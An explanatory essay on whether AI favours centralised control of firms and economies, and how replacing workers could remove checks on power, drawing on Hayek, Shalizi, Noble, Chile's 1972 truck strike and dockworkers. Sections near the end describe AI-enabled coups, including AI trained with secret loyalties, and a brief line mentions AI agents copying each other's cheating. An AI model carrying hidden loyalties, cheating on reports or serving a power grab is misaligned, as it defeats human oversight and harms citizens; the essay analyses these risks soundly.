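Most of that rise happened before modern AI, and mergers or cheaper transport could explain some of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say only that the figures are consistent with their theory, and that past trends may not continue. They also expect some decisions to stay local, because people may still do better in rare situations with little data, a distant computer may respond too slowly, and laws may require a human decision. They think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy, although local judgement may keep an advantage in turbulent periods, which Hayek would probably have said are normal in business.

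### A simplified example

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the bargaining. Suppose a company moves all decisions from its pump plants to headquarters. It loses £10 million a year because headquarters lacks the plants' local knowledge. It could gain up to £12 million a year by planning the plants together, if headquarters could process all the information. With AI, headquarters recovers some of the lost knowledge and achieves some of the possible gain.

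| Knowledge recovered | Coordination gain achieved | Remaining loss (£m) | Gain (£m) | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 9 | 4.8 | Local control |
| 70% | 40% | 3 | 4.8 | Central control |
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 10.8 | Central control |
| 70% | 90% | 3 | 10.8 | Central control |

Either improvement alone is enough to make centralising the better choice here. In the third row, it is better even though headquarters knows almost nothing about the lathe that drifts or the helpful supplier. Companies might therefore centralise even if Hayek is right that much local knowledge will never reach the centre.

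### Goldfarb's reply

The table is based on the assumption that plants can coordinate only through headquarters, but independent plants could also use AI to share orders and spare capacity. If this gained them £8 million a year and they kept all their local knowledge, local control would be slightly better than central control, which is worth £7.8 million in the last row of the table after subtracting the loss.

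Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, gives three reasons to expect AI to decentralize control. First, headquarters staff hold much of a chain's tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while franchise staff follow a written manual. AI could give that expertise to the franchisee, who might then leave the chain. Second, AI could let one person do work that used to need a department. Third, it may spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, so that almost everyone has it.

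Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, also points to online marketplaces such as Shopify, where a platform handles payments and data while thousands of sellers run their own businesses. This arrangement is an alternative to one big company, but it makes the sellers depend on the platform.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow out from the centre as well as into it, but still expect centralisation to prevail where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other. Industry is closer to that case than restaurants are, because a café can change its menu without telling the other branches, while a plant that changes its pump housing affects the foundry, the bearing supplier and the freight schedule.

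How much authority AI gets may also affect who benefits. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy in which experts help less knowledgeable workers with hard problems. In the model, AI that can work by itself mainly benefits the experts, who can use it for their routine work, while AI that only gives advice mainly benefits the least knowledgeable workers, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. Total output is higher when AI can work by itself, so a rule limiting AI to advice would spread the gains more widely but make them smaller.

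### Planning a whole economy by computer

Running a country's economy is a much larger problem than running twenty plants from one office. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, an essay on Soviet planning by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), treats the national plan as a mathematical problem. A planner needs a quantity to maximise, a full list of resources, and accurate knowledge of what every factory can make and which inputs it needs. The computer then looks for the best plan that the resources allow.

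Even the simplest version of the planning problem, in which doubling the inputs always doubles the output, soon takes too long to solve as products are added. If the number of constraints grows along with the number of products, *n*, the best general methods take time roughly proportional to *n*³·⁵. With 1,000 times as many products, they take about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012, good software could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the plan has to count the same product in each place as a separate product. With 1,000 places, the one-second calculation would take about a thousand years.

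By the same formula, a computer 1,000 times as fast can solve a problem only about seven times as large in the same time. Accepting a slightly worse plan saves little computing time. Fixed costs make planning harder still. For example, a train costs almost as much to run half empty as full, and no general method handles such problems well. Planners could split the economy into pieces and solve each separately, but Shalizi points out that the pieces would behave much like firms.

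This argument rules out only a plan that is guaranteed to be close to the best. A planner could still use rules of thumb to produce a fairly good plan in time, although nobody would know how much better it could have been. Shalizi's figures are also fourteen years old. A better algorithm would help far more than better hardware, but he saw no good reason to expect one.

The computing limit matters much less for a company. A manufacturer that plans 5,000 parts at 20 plants for each of 52 weeks has 5.2 million quantities to choose, which software in 2012 could have handled. Shalizi agrees that planning works within limited areas and that these areas will grow with computing power. Large companies already plan internally on a huge scale. AI is therefore likely to make very large companies practical long before a fully planned national economy.

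A recent simulation seems to favour central planning even for a whole economy. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with two kinds of market in artificial economies of 150 industries. The score combined eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality and pollution, so lower is better. The planner averaged about 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market and 0.31 for the other. It scored best in all fifteen main tests and in 100 more.

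The paper explains why this result is weak evidence about real economies. The program assigned 140 firms to 150 industries at random and let no new firms enter, so in a typical run about 40% of industries had none, while the planner set a target for every industry. The planner also had information on which inputs each industry needed, whereas the market's firms made goods without buying any inputs. The program assumed that the planner never violated people's rights. Fernández Salguero concludes that the simulation is a prototype for fairer tests and does not show that planning is superior.

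### Whose aims, and whose reports

Faster computers don't determine what a plan should maximise. Suppose snow leaves a national freight planner with 100 tonnes of flour for a city that wants 90 and an island that wants 20. If the aim is to keep delivery costs down, the best plan might send 90 tonnes to the city and 10 to the island. If the aim is to give both places the same share of what they want, the best plan sends about 82 tonnes to the city and 18 to the island.

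A real plan involves millions of such choices. Citizens could vote on a summary, but Shalizi notes that the planning staff would then have to fill in the details, which also depend on what people value. Markets don't avoid the problem either, because they give more weight to the wants of people with more money, and in extreme cases let the poor starve. A company has a clearer aim, profit, but its customers or workers may not share it.

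In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu makes the point with the example of Stalin, who had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as possible. Five million people died in the famine. Acemoglu doubts that AI could match what markets do, because Hayek's argument was about discovering new information as well as processing existing information. Even if it could, he would object to giving a central authority so much power.

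Better computers also don't stop managers from lying about what their plants can make. A manager whose plant can make 500 pumps a week has a reason to tell headquarters that it can make 400, because a lower target is easier to meet. Shalizi knows of no good mathematical way to deal with such lies. In Fernández Salguero's simulation, audits caught 91% of exaggerated reports and made lying a losing strategy, but only because the auditors received a fairly accurate signal of the truth.

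AI could give headquarters more accurate information about its plants. Sensors can record how many pumps left a plant and how long each machine ran, but they can't directly record how many pumps the plant could have made if everyone had tried harder. If AI agents write the reports, headquarters also has to worry about whether the agents are honest, because agents in Vaid's experiments readily copied each other's cheating.

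### Who programmed the machine tools

Factory workers and managers have fought over this kind of information before. In *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), the historian David Noble describes how American industry automated machine tools, which cut metal into parts. He asks whether the technology itself moved control from the workshop to the office, or whether people chose a technology that would.

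Engineers had two ways to automate machining. In record-playback, which General Electric and others developed in 1946 and 1947, a skilled machinist made the first part while the machine recorded the movements on tape so that it could repeat them. In numerical control, programmers in an office turned the drawing of a part into coded instructions, so the machinist no longer supplied the knowledge of how to make it.

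Numerical control won out over competing methods. The US Air Force spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959, and paid to install more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. The Air Force also pushed the industry to adopt a programming language that needed large computers and expert programmers, so many small firms could not use the technology.

The choice was partly technical, because the Air Force wanted aircraft parts too complex for record-playback. But Noble's interviews suggest that managers also wanted control. According to him, someone who saw a demonstration of record-playback said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." In Connecticut, two managers gave Noble several reasons why machine operators couldn't write simple programs. After he had answered every reason, one admitted that management didn't want operators to write them.

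Managers got less control than they had hoped. Metal parts bend, tools wear down and programs contain mistakes, so the machines still needed skilled workers beside them. These workers could also slow the machines down, and Noble often found the speed dials set to 70% or 80% of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130%. Others locked the dials, so operators couldn't correct faults.

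Noble's best evidence is a comparison of two factories that made similar products on the same type of computerised machine. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit the programs. If a program failed at night, the machine might stand idle until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, the operators learned programming and routinely changed the programs themselves. Their powerful union had hired researchers to study the new technology. The same equipment therefore allowed very different divisions of power.

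B. Kuttner, the head of a toolmaking company, disputed Noble's account in a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books about Noble's later book on the subject. He argued that small workshops were the main users of numerical control and that experienced machinists still ran the machines there. The journalist James Fallows replied that plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the equipment, but he also thought Noble overstated the claim that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

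Later research supports parts of both views. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* finds that industries more exposed to these machines between 1970 and 2010 became more productive and employed fewer production workers, although union members kept their jobs more often. Maryellen Kelley found that plants used programmable machines most efficiently when production workers did more of the programming. Her result weakens the argument that managers took over programming only because it was more efficient, though plants that trust their workers may also be better run in other ways.

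In a real company, senior managers usually decide how much authority to keep for themselves, and they may use AI to centralise decisions that would be better made at their plants. This is a problem for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, which assumes that everyone agrees at the start on who will own what.

### The factory and the model it runs on

The model also leaves out the company that supplies the AI. If the owner of the flour mills licenses a system from a developer, the owner can still sell the buildings, dismiss the staff and cut the power. But the developer sets the price, decides which requests the system will refuse, and can replace or retire it. The developer could also train the system to favour certain suppliers, and the owner might never notice.

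The owner's bargaining position against the developer gets weaker as the system learns. Ide and Talamàs point out that AI can store something like tacit knowledge in its parameters, where machines can use it but people can't read it. Suppose that after five years a developer's system can run every mill, and nobody at the mills knows how. The workers would have lost the local knowledge Hayek described, and headquarters would not have gained it. The developer would then be in a strong position to demand a share of the profits.

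A developer's power over the mills depends on how easily they can switch to another model. Goldfarb expects competition and openly available models to limit developers' power. Acemoglu worried that a large share of humanity might get its information from a single model, and named Google and Microsoft as the leaders. The market has changed since he wrote, but it is still concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through developers' paid services. That estimate is a year old and doesn't report factories' use separately.

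The main alternative is an open-weight model, which a company can download and run on its own computers. The developer can't switch off a downloaded copy or raise its price. Such models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon's new open model passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon's model failed more than twice as often, which could be acceptable for drafting production schedules but not for controlling a furnace.

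Governments can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, even though the president's executive order of that month disclaimed one.

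A pump plant that relied on one of the withdrawn models would have had to get through 19 days with four days' stock of bearings. It could have switched to an older model or another company's if somebody had already tested the replacement. The effect would have resembled the technical failure of a shared model, except that engineers couldn't have fixed it. Neither the plant's owner nor Anthropic had the final say. The government would have found it much harder to withdraw an open-weight model already running on the plant's own computers.

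## How replacing workers could remove a check on those in power

Whoever controls automated production, whether an owner, an AI supplier or a government, will have fewer people to persuade. Today the owner of the flour mills can't send all the flour to favoured towns unless millers, drivers and clerks cooperate. They can demand more money, work slowly, tell a journalist or stay at home. Governments also need people to collect taxes and serve as soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people power that doesn't come from any law. Automation could remove that power even if every system does what its owner intends.

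Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a ruler can lock people up, but nobody can confiscate their ability to work. She expects AI to make that ability worth much less, which would leave most people with nothing valuable to withhold.

Workers can lose leverage before they lose their jobs. Suppose a strike at a mill stops £50,000 worth of flour a day. If the owner installs machines that let a few managers maintain 80% of normal output during a strike, the same strike stops only £10,000 worth, even though the mill still employs everybody. Partial automation sometimes gives workers more leverage instead. If only ten technicians can restart twenty mills, each of them has far more leverage than a miller had. But an owner can buy the loyalty of ten people for much less than that of a thousand.

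### Truck owners against Allende

In October 1972 Chile's truck owners went on strike against the socialist government of Salvador Allende. According to an article in the collection *Chile*, the strike began in the remote southern province of Aisén, and almost all members of the truckers' guild owned only one or two trucks. They feared the government's plan for a state trucking agency. Shopkeepers and professionals soon joined them.

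The government had been building Project Cybersyn, a computer system for managing nationalised industry, with the British consultant Stafford Beer. It had four parts: a network of telex machines that sent typed messages between factories and a state agency, a program that looked for unusual changes in factories' figures, a simulation of the economy, and a control room. In *Project Cybersyn* (2022), his notes on Eden Medina's history of the project, Shalizi concludes that only the telex machines were of much use. Officials used them during the strike to coordinate the trucks they still controlled, but didn't use the program or the control room. Shalizi thinks telegrams would have worked just as well.

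Popular accounts often say the government got by with about 200 trucks while 40,000 were on strike. Americas Quarterly also gives the figure of 200, but says 50,000 trucks blockaded the streets of Santiago, which seems more likely to be a count for the whole country. With either count, the 200 trucks were at most half a percent of the striking fleet. They could still have helped feed Santiago, but they couldn't have kept the country's industry supplied. If each truck carried ten tonnes and made two trips a day, together they would have brought in more than a kilogram of food a day for each of the city's roughly three million people.

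Yet industry mostly kept going. Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, estimates that the strike cut industrial output by about 9%. He modelled how much each of twenty sectors should have suffered without trucks, then compared the predictions with monthly output. The four sectors the government prioritised did better than predicted, by an average of 17 index points. This is weak evidence that coordination helped, because four sectors picked at random would differ from the rest by as much about one time in ten. The benefit was also concentrated in sectors with state-owned companies, simple supply chains and help from the army. Edwards found no measurable protection for food and drink, which needed the most coordination.

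Allende ended the strike by bringing senior generals into his cabinet and making other concessions, though Shalizi thinks the telex network bought the government time and a better bargaining position. The government could use the network to tell drivers which roads were open, but it still needed drivers who were willing to take them.

With driverless trucks, the outcome would have depended on who controlled the software. The strike might have failed on the first day if the government did, while leaders of the truck owners' guild, if it had control, could have stopped the country's freight without persuading thousands of members to park their trucks. Chile also shows that this check can work against an elected government. The army helped Allende through the strike, then overthrew him eleven months later.

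### Dockworkers and the right to refuse machines

American dockworkers have used their bargaining power to limit automation that could weaken it. On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. They returned after three days with an offer of a 62% pay rise over six years, and left automation for later talks. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 bans terminals and equipment that work without any human involvement. Employers may introduce partly automated machinery in return for staffing guarantees.

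The dockworkers were in an unusually strong position because containers pile up within hours when nobody unloads them. They also had political help. President Biden, whose party faced an election five weeks later, declined to seek a court order suspending the strike, and Donald Trump backed the union on automation in December. The west coast union, by contrast, accepted employers' right to automate in 2008, and some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach now move containers around their yards with few people.

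In both cases, people could stop freight. The Chilean government responded by finding substitutes for them, while the American employers agreed to limit their use of substitutes. Those limits last until September 2030, when the union will have to bargain again. Its position will depend on how much of the work still requires its members. Dockworkers' interests can also differ from the public's, since importers and their customers pay for slower or more expensive ports.

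### A small group with obedient AI

The worry about lost leverage splits into two arguments. The first is that someone could deliberately use obedient AI to seize power or make existing power permanent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. According to Forethought's summary, they think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could succeed even in an established democracy. They identify three dangers:

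- Leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal to them personally, and so wouldn't refuse an illegal order.
- Somebody could train AI to have a secret loyalty, so that it worked normally for a government or army until its real master needed it.
- A few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves and use them to gain power until they were ready to act.

Workers can bring down a new government by refusing to cooperate, a check that loyal AI systems could remove. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed a civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. They met little armed resistance, but millions of workers went on strike, the city lost water and power, and officials at the ministries and the central bank refused to cooperate. Kapp gave up after four days. If his supporters had controlled automated power stations, railways and ministries, the strike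 would have done them much less harm. Control of industry therefore matters most after a takeover, when the new rulers have to keep people fed and soldiers supplied.

Leaders can't be sure of their soldiers' loyalty either. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, members of parliament got into their building and voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited this to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. A commander could train an AI system to carry out such orders fully.

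The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to Hadshar's problem profile for 80,000 Hours. A leader who could do the same work with AI wouldn't have to convince so many people that the project was acceptable. The profile also describes ways power could become concentrated without a coup, such as a company becoming so rich that it can ignore governments. In her interview, Hadshar imagined an America that still holds elections in which candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

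There are good reasons to doubt this argument. The profile accepts that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that seizing one government is far from controlling the world. People who already have power will fight to keep it. Would-be dictators may also hesitate to rely on AI they suspect could turn on them. Nobody has yet deployed an AI workforce that could replace an army or a civil service, so the argument rests on a forecast of what AI will be able to do and on old coups that failed for lack of cooperation.

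### Disempowerment that nobody plans

The second argument, gradual disempowerment, is that people lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them, without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and governments serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The second, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true, is that these institutions can't function without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

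Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century. If AI does the same work for less, that money will go to whoever owns the AI. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and then collapse before machines can do everything. If that is right, good wages in the early years of automation would be weak evidence about what comes later.

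People who lose their wages also lose influence as customers. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, so businesses mostly make what households want. In the milder version of the argument, households live well on dividends or state payments, but a growing share of production serves other buyers, such as companies building data centres. In the harsher version, those buyers bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people can't afford necessities.

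It may seem odd that businesses would destroy their own market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show how this could happen even if every firm sees it coming. In their model, replacing a worker saves a firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also costs the whole industry ℓ in lost sales, because the worker has less to spend. With *N* equal firms, the one that makes the cut bears only ℓ/*N* of that loss. It will therefore want to automate whenever

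*s* > ℓ / *N*

although the firms together gain only if *s* is greater than ℓ.

Suppose a firm saves £70 a day by replacing a worker who earns £100 with an AI that costs £30. The worker used to spend half their income on the industry's products and recovers 30% of the lost wage elsewhere, so the industry loses £35 in sales. If ten firms share that loss equally, the firm that replaced the worker loses only £3.50. Suppose also that the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to £100 for the hardest. Each firm will then automate 66.5% of its tasks, although all of them would make the most profit at 35%. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss.

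This supports the claim that competition can push firms further than any of them would like. An agreement to hold back wouldn't last, because each firm would gain by breaking it. The basic model assumes one industry, fixed wages and owners who buy nothing from that industry, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when they relax these assumptions. The model also differs from gradual disempowerment in that the owners end up poorer, so they have a reason to support a law that restrains them all. If other buyers replace households, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, owners may have no such reason.

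A government that relies on taxing people's earnings has a reason to want them educated and productive, and has to worry about whether they will pay. One that gets most of its money from AI companies has more reason to please those companies. Competition between countries adds pressure to replace people, since a government that insists on human officials and soldiers may fear falling behind one that doesn't, especially if automated industry makes its rival's economy grow rapidly.

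Kulveit and colleagues don't expect the economy, culture and government to keep one another in check. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which makes the next replacement easier. Their paper supports each step with historical examples but doesn't estimate how strong these effects are or how long the process would take.

### Resistance, votes and courts

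Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow them down, such as people noticing threats and organising against them. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's social protections perhaps softening the shock.

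The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. But they can work indirectly. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, found that English constituencies close to the Swing Riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Few of the rioters could vote, so they influenced the election by frightening those who could. Parliament extended the vote the following year.

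His critique makes it seem unlikely that people would lose power without a fight, but it is weaker evidence about who would win. All his examples come from societies that still needed workers and human soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest. Resistance is probably most likely to succeed while people can still withhold their labor, as the dockworkers did, which is before most of them feel an urgent need to resist.

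People also have sources of influence other than their labour. Retired people do little paid work and rarely strike, yet few politicians in democracies dare to cut pensions, because retired people vote in large numbers. Courts can order a government to pay what it owes to someone with no economic importance. Governments already tax profits and land as well as wages, and many people own shares, directly or through pension funds.

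Each of these protections has a weak point. Pensioners draw some of their support from workers who expect to retire. A court needs somebody to enforce its rulings, and in Seoul a parliamentary vote was enough partly because soldiers hadn't stopped it. The richest tenth of American households hold almost nine tenths of the shares that households own. Votes and courts can therefore work without workers' leverage, as long as the people or machines that carry out official decisions keep following the law.

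### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most rely on oil or gas. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a government can become less responsive to its citizens when it needs them less. Such a government can also use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Statistical studies disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make them less democratic. Many oil states were poor autocracies before anyone found oil, which makes it hard to know what oil changed.

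Norway is the best-known counterexample. Oil companies made the first big discovery there in 1969, more than half a century after all adults had gained the vote. The state put much of the revenue into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, and a widely accepted guideline limits how much the government may spend from it each year. Botswana, which is rich in diamonds, has held regular elections since 1966, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since then. But in Kuwait, where oil funds nearly all government spending, the emir suspended the elected parliament that same year.

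Existing democracies would receive their AI revenue after building courts, parties and a free press, so they would start from a position more like Norway's than Kuwait's. That is encouraging, but Norway's experience doesn't show what happens when a government no longer depends on its people's work and taxes. Even with the oil money, most Norwegian adults still work and pay substantial taxes, and their unions are strong.

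Even an autocratic oil state needs workers. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the shah's revenue, and he fled in January 1979. A ruler with automated oilfields would have kept the money coming in. Oil states are therefore a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their mixed record suggests that good institutions can survive losing one check, but it doesn't show that they could survive losing several.

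### Remedies that pull against each other

Broad ownership would replace wages with income from capital. If every citizen held shares in the automated mills, people could still buy bread and might have some say in how the mills were run. This would offset the lost income in the argument about a gradual loss of power, but it would do little to stop a coup.

A lot depends on whether people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A state fund avoids this, but leaves officials in charge of the shares. For example, Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the state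 would gain leverage over people who live on its payments, at the same time as those people lose their leverage over it.

Competition policy could stop one company from owning most of a country's mills or supplying all its AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one developer's hidden instructions can't affect every system. These measures help guard against a coup or corporate domination, but they could speed up gradual disempowerment. In the layoff example, splitting a monopoly into ten firms raises automation from 35% to 66.5% of tasks.

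Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would correct that by taxing a firm for each task it automates, with the tax equal to the sales its rivals lose as a result. In the example the tax would be £31.50, and the ten firms would then stop at 35%. They argue that a basic income would help people who had lost their jobs but wouldn't change any firm's reason to cut the next one. But a country that was alone in taxing automation might lose business to others, so Kulveit and colleagues expect that without international agreement, limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps.

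Public control of key systems, such as the software that directs national freight, would move the power to decide which towns get flour from a private owner to the government. Chile's truck owners feared roughly this in 1972. 80,000 Hours acknowledges a similar trade-off in government oversight of AI companies, which could stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Parliament could reduce the danger by requiring several regional authorities to approve any change in who gets supplies, but this would slow decisions in an emergency.

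The remedy that most directly targets coups is AI that refuses unlawful orders, as a conscientious soldier might. Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules against using AI for coups and to audit their systems for secret loyalties. Refusals would restore part of the check that human soldiers and officials provide, but the people who train the system would decide what counts as unlawful. This could give a developer a veto over an elected government. A ruler who controlled the legislature could also change the law to make the orders lawful.

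Making AI systems obey the law would also do nothing to slow gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone breaking the law. A law-abiding freight system might have refused to supply Kapp's troops during the 1920 putsch in Germany, but it would have unloaded ships throughout the 2024 American dockworkers' strike, because American law allows employers to replace workers who strike over pay.
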